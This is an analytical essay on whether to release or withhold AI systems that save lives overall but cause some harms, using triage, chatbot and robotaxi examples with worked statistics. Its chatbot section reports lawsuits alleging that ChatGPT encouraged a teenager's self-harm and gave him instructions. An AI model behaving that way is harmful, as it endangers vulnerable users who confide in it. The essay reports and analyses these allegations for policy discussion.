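# Whether to withhold AI systems with known failures when they help most people

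## The decision, its terms and a worked example

Some AI systems make fewer harmful errors than the people they replace, but make different ones. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency may catch many dangerous conditions that nurses miss, and still miss a few that nurses would have caught. If hospitals adopt it, fewer patients will die, but some of those who do would have lived if nurses had ranked them. The developer may know this before release, and may even have an estimate of how many such deaths there will be. The developer, the hospitals and the regulator have to decide whether to put the system into use or withhold it because of the people it will hurt. Robotaxis raise the same problem, since they may crash less often than human drivers and still injure some people whom a human driver would not have hit.

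Hardly anyone thinks that a system must be free of error before release. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 9*) requires the makers of a high-risk system to remove or reduce risks as far as is technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". That wording does not settle what makes a risk acceptable when some people gain from the system and others bear the risk.

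### Terms

A known failure mode is a kind of error that a system makes at some estimated rate, even if nobody knows whom it will affect next. In medical triage, the obvious example is under-triage, which means rating a patient's condition as less urgent than it is. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) lists under-triage among the measurable risks of triage tools that patients use themselves. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-rated the urgency in 23 of 415 emergency test runs.

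Misuse is a separate problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes it from mistakes by intent: in misuse the user is the adversary, while mistakes come from the complexity of the real world. Both can be predictable, so predictability alone does not separate them. EU law has a category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A developer can predict that some patients will exaggerate their symptoms to jump the queue, just as it can predict that the system will overlook some heart attacks, but the patients whose heart attacks are overlooked did nothing wrong.

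An unforeseen accident also happens in proper use, but nobody had identified that kind of error beforehand, so nobody had decided to accept it. Once engineers understand the cause and can estimate how often it will recur, that kind of error is a known failure mode, and keeping the system running is a decision to accept more such accidents.

Whether an error counts against a system depends on the baseline, which is what would happen without the system. Usually, people would do the same work and make errors of their own. If the system misses a patient whom a nurse would also have missed, the patient is no worse off. Aggregate benefit is total gains minus total losses across everyone affected, measured against the baseline.

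The choice of baseline can settle a moral question without anyone noticing. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% survive, yet doctors favour the first. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier explained this preference by comparing each treatment with no treatment. By that measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

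Beckers and colleagues reach the same ranking with different numbers, because they compare each treatment with every alternative and take a cure as the normal outcome. By their count, Treatment 2 harms everyone it kills, which is 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms the 16% who die under it but would have lived under Treatment 2. They object to the no-treatment standard because it implies that a doctor who treated nobody would harm nobody. Likewise, if harm from an AI system is judged against the world without it, a developer who withholds the system harms no one by definition, however many people it would have saved. It is safer to use that world only as a baseline for working out who gains and who loses, and to leave open whether a developer who withholds the system wrongs the people it would have saved.

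Withholding a system means not releasing it to anyone, or taking it away from all users after release. It covers two measures that European law separates. "Withdrawal" stops a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and "recall" disables a system that organisations already have, or takes it out of service. A hospital that uses a system for some patients but not others is restricting it, which is a different remedy.

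### Three moral theories

Consequentialism is the view that the right choice is the one with the best overall outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic utilitarian form, in which an act is right if and only if the total good for all minus the total bad for all is greater than for any alternative. Utilitarians also give equal weight to equal benefits, whoever receives them, but a consequentialist can reject this separate claim and give more weight to benefits for the worst off.

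A deontological constraint is a moral limit on how one may treat people that applies even when crossing it would produce a better total outcome. In the standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy one for the organs, but must not. Some deontologists think these limits are absolute. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) note in *Constraints* that others allow exceptions, especially when nothing else would avert a catastrophe.

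Contractualism is the view that an act or policy must be justifiable to each person it affects, taken one at a time. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would disallow it. Many people's small complaints therefore cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractualism*). In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon regrets the name, which is slightly misleading because the view rests on the reasons individuals have and not on any agreement between them.

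### The triage example

The numbers in this example are invented. One million patients a year use an AI triage system. Without it, nurses would do the work alone and 400 of those patients would die of missed conditions, a risk of 4 in 10,000 for each patient. With it, 300 die. If only deaths count, the aggregate benefit is 100 lives a year. The example has two versions, which differ in who dies.

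| Version and group | Patients | Deaths without the system | Deaths with the system | Risk without, per 10,000 | Risk with, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: ordinary patients | 950,000 | 380 | 270 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Concentrated: patients with a rare condition | 50,000 | 20 | 30 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Scattered: all patients | 1,000,000 | 400 | 300 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A failure is concentrated when its victims belong to a group that can be identified in advance. Suppose that 50,000 of the patients have a rare condition, already in their records, which makes serious illness look harmless on the questions the system asks. Deaths among them rise from 20 to 30, while deaths among everyone else fall from 380 to 270. On the simplest reading of these figures, the system saves the lives of 110 patients without the condition and causes the deaths of 10 who have it. Nobody knows in advance which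 10 they will be, only that they will be among the 50,000 whose records show the condition.

Radiology has a close real counterpart. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 87 AI devices that flag suspicious scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, and most look for a single condition. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) at the agency used simulations to compare reading queues that use such devices with a queue in which the radiologist reads scans in order of arrival. In one simulation, one device looked for blocked large arteries in the brain and another for subdural haemorrhage, a type of bleeding, but none looked for subarachnoid haemorrhage, another urgent type. Average waits fell for patients with the first two conditions and rose significantly for patients with the third.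 An evaluation confined to the conditions the devices target would not have shown the longer waits. The finding rests on queueing theory and simulation, without clinical confirmation, and concerns waiting times rather than deaths, but it shows how a device can disadvantage people it was not built to assess.

A scattered failure could affect anyone, and no one can predict whom. In this version, the system's better judgement saves 150 of the 400 patients who would have died under the nurses, and the other 250 still die. Another 50 patients, who would have lived under the nurses, die because of the system's errors, so the total is 300 deaths, as before.

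A hospital could not get the figures 150 and 50 from its records, because each patient goes through only one kind of triage. In a review of a dispute about precision medicine, Beckers and colleagues restate that the average effect of a treatment equals the probability that it benefits a patient minus the probability that it harms one. Here that is 0.00015 − 0.00005 = 0.0001. A trial that compared death rates would find the 0.0001 but could not split it into its parts from the rates alone. A fall of 100 deaths could mean 100 people saved and nobody killed, or 400 saved and 300 killed. The example stipulates the split. In practice, the family of one of the 300 patients who die in the example might never learn whether their relative was among the 50.

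### The same total, different objections

The people affected can object to different things in each version, even though the number of deaths alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

In the concentrated version, a patient with the rare condition has grounds to complain even before anyone is harmed, because the system raises that patient's risk by 2 in 10,000. It lowers an ordinary patient's risk by about 1.2 in 10,000, so each patient with the rare condition loses more safety than any ordinary patient gains. The rare-condition group's share of the deaths also doubles, from 5% to 10%, though its share of the patients stays at 5%. Individual losses need not be larger than individual gains. In a simpler simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, with one device and two conditions, the average time saved for the target patients was always greater than the average delay for the others.

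Beckers and colleagues isolate this kind of complaint by comparing two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. Under one policy the victims all come from an identifiable population, such as poor African Americans, while under the other they are effectively chosen at random. The total harm is the same, but most people would judge the policies very differently. To capture this, Beckers and colleagues add a penalty to the total harm whenever the average harm to a group listed in advance exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set margin. In the triage example, the system causes 2 deaths per 10,000 patients with the rare condition, against 0.1 per 10,000 patients overall. The formula can account for the objection, but somebody has to choose the numbers that determine whether this gap triggers the penalty and how much the penalty weighs against 100 lives.

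In the scattered version nobody has this complaint, because every patient's risk falls from 4 to 3 in 10,000, and a patient who cared only about surviving would choose the system. The objection comes afterwards, on behalf of the 50 people who died and would otherwise have lived, five times as many as in the concentrated version. This matters to anyone who thinks that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Beckers and colleagues discuss a rule, which critics read into work by Mueller and Pearl, that a doctor should treat only if the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm multiplied by some factor of one or more. Applied to triage, the factor is how many prevented deaths count as much as one caused death. The concentrated system prevents 110 deaths and causes 10, so the rule allows its release if the factor is below 11. The scattered system prevents 150 and causes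 50, so the factor must be below 3. A regulator who set the factor at 5 would release the concentrated system and withhold the scattered one. A regulator who worried mainly about concentrating risk on one group would lean towards the opposite choice.

Whether a failure is scattered or concentrated also depends on what people know. Suppose researchers found that most of the 50 victims in the scattered version carried the same gene variant, and that carriers were safer with the nurses. The same people would die, but the failure would now be concentrated, and every living carrier would have grounds to object before the next death.

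## What must be known about a failure

The triage example gives the death counts, but a real hospital would have to find them, along with several facts that the counts don't include.

A system's error rate means little unless we also know how bad the errors are. Some under-triaged patients get help a day late and come to no harm. The 300 deaths in the triage example could come from 3,000 missed conditions, if one in ten is fatal, or from 30,000, if one in a hundred is. If there were 30,000, most of the missed patients would stay well for a while, so a nurse who rechecked the waiting room might catch many of them. If there were 3,000, the hospital would do better to find out what those patients have in common.

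Deciding whether to withhold a system requires knowing whom it fails and why, and these two questions usually have to be answered together. Suppose the deaths it causes are concentrated among patients with a rare condition. Engineers who know how the condition misleads the system can say which patients to warn, and can predict that deaths will rise if a hospital with many such patients adopts it. If they know only the failure rate, they have to assume it will be the same at the next hospital.

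The same hospital needs to know how its nurses perform. It may never have measured this, because a nurse's misjudgement often leaves no record. Software logs every decision, so comparing the two can be unfair.

Finally, it matters whether anyone can repair the failure, and how soon. If engineers need a month to add the missing question, the hospital can weigh using the system now against waiting a month for a better one. If nobody knows how to repair it, the hospital doesn't have the second option. A repair also changes the system slightly, so somebody has to measure its failure rates again.

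### How much a clean record proves

Some failures are so rare that a developer has never seen one. Suppose that a system handles n patients and none of them dies. If each patient's risk of death is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one that satisfies

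(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures is called the rule of three. After 7,500 patients without a death, a hospital could conclude that the risk is below 4 in 10,000, the nurses' rate in the triage example.

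The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, warns that using the rule to label side effects can make some unobserved ones look more common than they are. The opposite mistake is to treat the absence of recorded harm as proof of safety. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, in how many patients, and for how long. A hospital that never follows up the patients it sends home will record few deaths among them, however many the system causes.

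*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its developer would need about 275 million miles without a death, which is the n for which 3/n equals 1.09 per 100 million. The paper's exact formula gives the same answer. It is n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

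Google's test fleet had by then driven 1.3 million miles without a death. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one. Even 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. If the fleet's true death rate were the same as that of human drivers, developers would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone, though commercial robotaxi fleets have since driven far enough to allow some comparisons with human drivers.

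The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND argument but states that neither the car nor the way people use it may change while the miles are being counted. Yet developers update software constantly. Strictly speaking, the count must restart after an update that changes how a car brakes, unless engineers have some other reason to think that the earlier miles still apply.

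### An average can hide a group

The rule of three also applies within subgroups, but it gives much weaker assurances there because they contain fewer patients. Suppose a hospital network tries the triage system on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have the rare condition. At the system's true rate of 6 deaths per 10,000, there is a 74% chance that none of the 500 dies. The developer could then correctly report that no patient with the condition had died, but the upper bound on their risk would still be 3/500, or 60 in 10,000. That is ten times the true rate and fifteen times the nurses' rate.

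A full year of use gives better evidence. Total deaths fall from 400 to 300. If the system made no difference, deaths would typically vary by about 20 from year to year, so a fall of 100 is very unlikely to be chance. Among patients with the rare condition, 30 die where 20 would have been expected. If their risk had not changed, 30 or more deaths would occur by chance about 2% of the time, assuming that deaths are independent and that the expected 20 is exact. An analyst who looked only at the total would see a clear success and have no reason to check these patients separately.

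An analyst who did look further could also be misled by chance. If the hospitals check 50 groups of patients, sorted by age, diagnosis and so on, about one group would show an excess this large by luck, even if the system harmed none of them. The rare-condition result is more credible if engineers can show that the condition produces misleading answers to the system's questions, because that evidence does not depend on the death count.

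The hospitals could also wait for a second year of evidence. If the pattern repeated, there would be 60 deaths over two years where 40 were expected, and an excess that large would occur by chance about 1 time in 500. But if the failure is real, about ten more people in that group would die because of it during the second year. The second year also might not give a clear signal, because with a true average of 30 deaths a year, nearly half of all years would have fewer than 30.

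### Chatbots and suicide

General-purpose chatbots are a much harder case, because nobody can fill in even a rough version of the triage table for them. People use chatbots for homework, recipes and computer code, and some of the same people tell the chatbot they want to die. A reply may calm someone down, persuade them to call a friend, or encourage them to attempt suicide.

The best-known estimates of how often this happens come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees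 one million users in mental distress*. Some users show both kinds of sign, so the two numbers overlap.

These estimates are fragile because, as OpenAI itself explains, the cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of users with suicidal intentions and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, 1,500 of them suicidal, it would flag 1,350 correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. Halving the rate of false alarms would then cut the number of flagged users by more than 40%, even if nobody's state of mind had changed. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

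The figures also count people in distress, not failures. To measure failures, OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader judged 91% of the updated GPT-5 model's replies to be as OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, and it says that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore not give the number of dangerous conversations a week. For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in replies that did not fully comply with its guidelines. It did not publish the starting rate, so the new rate is also unknown.

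It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a failure. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI knew of this failure mode in the sense that it had described the error and measured it in tests, but it had no estimate of how many people die because of it.

#### The Raine case

Plaintiffs suing OpenAI try to establish the link for particular people. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025, sued the company over his death. He had begun using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. According to the complaint, as summarised in Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, the chatbot later encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in how to do it. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists the parents' claims, which include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

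In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied having caused the death, said that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and blamed misuse of the product. If this was misuse, it looks reasonably foreseeable under EU law, since a developer can predict that some people in crisis will try to get around a refusal.

No court has decided who is right. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By December there were 33, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, under which a maker is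 liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety while its products were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California sued in November, alleging inadequate safeguards (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). These cases depend partly on what OpenAI knew, and they may make internal safety tests public. Lawsuits cannot supply a death rate, however, because families sue when someone has died and they have found the conversations. A family whose child felt better after talking to a chatbot has no reason to sue and may never learn of the conversation.

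#### Trials of therapy chatbots

Randomised trials can measure benefits, though so far they have tested purpose-built therapy chatbots. In an early trial, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) assigned 70 young adults either to Woebot, a chatbot with largely scripted replies based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or to an e-book about depression. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more in the Woebot group. Anxiety fell in both groups, with no clear difference between them.

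*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that generates its own replies, as ChatGPT does. Of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, 106 had access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 stayed on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group, where depression symptoms fell by about half on average.

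These benefits are real, but the trials measured them against a weak alternative. People on a waiting list get nothing, whereas someone without a chatbot might talk to a friend or a doctor. Staff also monitored the Therabot conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot. Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide. Even if none of the 106 Therabot users had died, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their risk at 2.8% over the trial. The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so a chatbot could multiply that risk many times and such a trial could still end without a death.

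If about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, a trial would need roughly 15 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in that rate. A trial that enrolled only people at ten times the usual risk would still need about 1.5 million in each group.

#### Why nobody can count the deaths

ChatGPT has enough users for a comparison on that scale, but they were not assigned to it at random, so a simple count of deaths among them is unreliable evidence of its effect. If its 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the worldwide rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of those people would have talked to it about suicide, and in some of those conversations it would have replied badly. A disturbing transcript can therefore show that the chatbot failed someone without showing that the person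 would otherwise have lived.

If the chatbot raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent as many. To tell which had happened, a researcher would need to know to within 1% how many users would have died by suicide without the chatbot. This is hard to estimate because users differ from the general population in age, country and reasons for seeking company from a machine, and suicide rates change by more than 1% from year to year for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

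Deaths that a chatbot prevents are even harder to trace than deaths it causes. A coroner investigating a suicide may find a conversation on the person's phone, but a prevented suicide leads to no investigation. The developer has the conversation but usually doesn't learn what happened to the user afterwards. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

It is also unclear which column of the table the most vulnerable users belong in. People who are already suicidal are the most likely to be harmed by a bad reply, so the failure is partly concentrated among them. But a good reply could also matter most to them, particularly if they have nobody else to talk to. Withholding the chatbot from all of them might remove both the harm and the help, and an age limit would do the same for those it excluded.

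### Who has to prove what

When the evidence cannot settle whether a system does more good than harm, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Ordinary statistical tests involve this choice because they start from an assumption that the evidence must overturn. Kalra and Paddock start by assuming that driverless cars are at least as dangerous as human drivers, and ask how much evidence would show otherwise. A critic who had to prove harm would start by assuming that driverless cars are no more dangerous.

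If a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, then by the rule of three its true death rate could still be as high as 3 per 100 million miles. That is nearly three times the human rate, so the developer has not proved its case. The critic would need at least four deaths, because human drivers would cause three or more over the same distance about 10% of the time by chance. With three or fewer deaths, neither side has met a 5% standard of proof. The same data would therefore keep the cars off the road if the developer bears the burden of proof, and on it if the critic does.

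One answer is that the developer must prove a system is safe before releasing it. Drug companies in the United States already work under a similar rule, because they need approval to sell a new medicine. The developer chose to build the system, profits from it and can pay for the tests, while the people at risk may not know they are part of an experiment. Also, if a lack of evidence counts in favour of release, a developer does better by not looking for harm, since anything it finds can only hurt its case.

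For rare harms, though, this answer can amount to a ban. It would keep a test fleet of a hundred cars off the market for 12.5 years even if they never killed anyone, and for far longer if they did. Kalra and Paddock point out that the better the cars become, the harder their safety is to demonstrate, because there are fewer failures to count. Proving a system's effect on suicide would require a trial with millions of people, which would be hard to distinguish from a release. Meanwhile, people the system would have saved die without it, and nobody has to prove that those deaths are acceptable.

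The opposite answer is that critics must show net harm before anyone withholds a system. Its supporters can say that most technologies reach the public this way, that adults are entitled to use what they find helpful, and that a few terrible cases prove little about a service with 800 million users. The last point is arithmetically correct, but the same arithmetic makes it impossible for critics to prove net harm. They would have to detect a 1% change in the suicide rate without access to the conversations, in a population only the developer can identify, while the developer keeps changing the model. OpenAI's own test scores rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. By the time a critic had proved net harm from the earlier version, the company could truthfully reply that hardly anyone still used it.

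In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's supreme court held that an injured person who shows that a product's design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The injured person has to prove causation in only one case, and the burden of justifying the design falls on the manufacturer, which knows it best. Whether the Raines can use this rule depends on the dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If they can, the court would compare ChatGPT's design with a safer one that the company could feasibly have used, which is a narrower question than whether ChatGPT should exist.

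Something similar seems right for the decision to release. It is reasonable to demand what the developer can find out at modest cost, such as how often its model gives dangerous replies in ordinary use, but not a count of deaths that neither side can produce. If the developer keeps the rate of dangerous replies to itself, it is reasonable to hold that against it. The developer could also introduce each new safeguard for a random half of its users first and compare what happens to the two groups. To count deaths, it would have to link its users to death records, with serious consequences for their privacy. Without doing that, it could still learn whether the safeguard leads more people to seek help.

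## Adding up benefits and harms, and the cost of waiting

If the evidence is good enough to fill in the triage table, a consequentialist has a fairly simple sum to do. For each group of patients, take the risk of death with nurses alone (r₀), subtract the risk with the system (r₁), and multiply by the number of patients (n). Then add up the groups:

aggregate benefit = Σ n × (r₀ − r₁)

In the concentrated version, the system saves a net 110 lives a year among ordinary patients. Among patients with the rare condition, the net change is 50,000 × (0.0004 − 0.0006) = −10 lives, so the total is 100 lives saved a year.

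The sum compares the 300 deaths under the system with the 400 under the nurses. No available option has zero deaths, so a standard of perfection would rule out the nurses as well as the system. For a consequentialist, the 300 deaths are a reason to look for something better, but they are a reason to withhold the system only if withholding it leads to fewer deaths.

Hospitals rarely know the risks exactly, so the calculation has to use expected values, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose the hospitals' statisticians estimate a 75% chance that the system saves 100 lives a year and a 25% chance that it causes 100 extra deaths a year. The expected benefit is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 100 = 50 lives saved a year, which still favours release.

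The case for release is stronger if the hospitals can reverse it. If deaths rose from 400 to 500 in the first year, they would probably notice and could withdraw the system. They would learn the same thing more slowly from a small trial, and would miss the chance to save most of the 50 people the system is expected to save that year. But if they had laid off the nurses who used to do the ranking, they could not easily go back, and a trial might be worth the delay.

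### The cost of waiting

A developer could repair the fault before release. Suppose the repair brings patients with the rare condition back to the nurses' death rate and changes nothing for anyone else. Deaths would then be 270 + 20 = 290 a year. Until the repair is ready, 300 people die each year if the hospitals use the faulty system, and 400 if they don't. Releasing the faulty system therefore results in 10 more deaths a year than the repaired system would, and withholding it results in 110 more.

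Let R be the number of years the repair takes if the system is already in use, and W the number it takes if the developer withholds the system. Over a period of H years, long enough to include the repair, the deaths are:

- release now: 300R + 290(H − R) = 290H + 10R
- withhold until repaired: 400W + 290(H − W) = 290H + 110W

Release leads to fewer deaths whenever 10R is less than 110W, or R is less than 11W. Withholding therefore leads to fewer deaths only if release would make the repair take more than 11 times as long. If engineers could repair the withheld system in six months, withholding it until then would lead to 55 deaths. Release would lead to as many only if the repair then took five and a half years.

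A delay that long is possible. Once hospitals have paid for the system, the developer has less reason to hurry, especially when the fault affects only 5% of patients. If the developer never repaired the fault, releasing the system without waiting would lead to 10 additional deaths a year for as long as the hospitals kept it. After five and a half years, the six-month wait would have saved as many lives as it lost, unless something better had replaced the system by then.

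Release could also speed up the repair. A trial with 500 rare-condition patients would probably record no deaths among them, whereas a full year of use would result in 30, and engineers could study those cases. This argument is uncomfortable because it treats patients' deaths as information, but adding up benefits and harms doesn't account for that discomfort.

The threshold of eleven comes from the invented numbers. If the repair removes only the deaths that the system causes, the threshold is the deaths it prevents divided by the deaths it causes. In the scattered version that is 150 divided by 50, so withholding saves more lives if release makes the repair take more than three times as long. The comparison also assumes an all-or-nothing choice. A hospital that could leave the rare-condition patients to its nurses would immediately reduce deaths to 290.

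### RAND's model of driverless cars

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns automated cars. In *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, Kalra and Groves (2017) described a model they had built at RAND, a non-profit research institute, to estimate road deaths in each year with and without automated cars. Users enter assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade them, how much extra driving they cause, and how human driving changes. Kalra and Groves did not claim to predict any of these inputs.

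Researchers ran 500 scenarios to compare policies that would allow autonomous vehicles onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. According to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination they explored in the long term.

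RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040 and account for 80% of driving after 30 years. These save 580,000 lives by 2070, so the delay leads to about 520,000 more deaths.

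Much of this gap must come from the time drivers take to replace their cars. The early cars have a 20-year head start and still have a 10-year lead when they reach 80% of driving, even though the late cars become nearly perfect only five years after the early ones. The usual explanation, that cars improve because developers learn from more situations as the cars drive more miles, accounts for only part of the gap in these two scenarios. In the terms of the triage example, this is release shortening the time a repair takes. If people bought nearly perfect cars much faster than in these scenarios, waiting would do less harm.

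Extra driving matters most for cars that are only slightly safer. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points out that if automated cars were 20% safer per mile but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. For a car that is 10% safer, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit. The RAND model lets users include this effect, but the 1.1 million figure, quoted without it, represents only one of 500 scenarios.

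#### The risk of a backlash

Kalra did not recommend the most permissive policy, even though it did best in the model. She warned that a backlash after one crash, even by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. The right threshold, she thought, was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle start-up. RAND states that neither he nor his companies influenced the research.)

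Single crashes have ended whole programmes since then. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. According to Zipper, California regulators also fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the crash, so the company's conduct may have hurt it as much as the crash did. Public anger has not stopped the industry so far. Other companies carried on, although in November 2026 California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, from freeways after incidents that included an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock (Center for Auto Safety, *Autonomously Unsafe*, 2026).

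The waiting calculation can include this risk. Suppose the triage repair takes a year whether or not hospitals are using the system. Releasing it now saves 110 − 10 = 100 lives compared with waiting. But suppose an early death might also cause a scandal that keeps even the repaired system out of hospitals, which would lose 110 lives a year. Release is then the worse choice if the probability of the scandal, multiplied by the number of years lost, exceeds 100/110, or about 0.9. A one-in-ten chance of losing the system for ten years would be enough. A consequentialist has to count these deaths even if the public's reaction is mistaken.

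### The robotaxi record

Driverless cars did not go on sale to American consumers in 2020, as they did in RAND's first scenario. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year and later expanded to other cities. In September 2026, Waymo published results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reported 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. All these figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* adds that there were 93% fewer crashes involving pedestrians and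 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The total benefit is still small because the fleet is small. Earlier in 2026, when Waymo's cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, the company estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash about every eight days, or around 46 a year. By comparison, about 100 people die on US roads every day.

The main outside check is the study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. They could not compare the companies' crashes directly with those of human drivers, because companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal government, while human drivers report only about half their crashes to the police. They therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.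 They answered yes or maybe for 159, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

Those cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles of driving. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 per million miles. The Waymo rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

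| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

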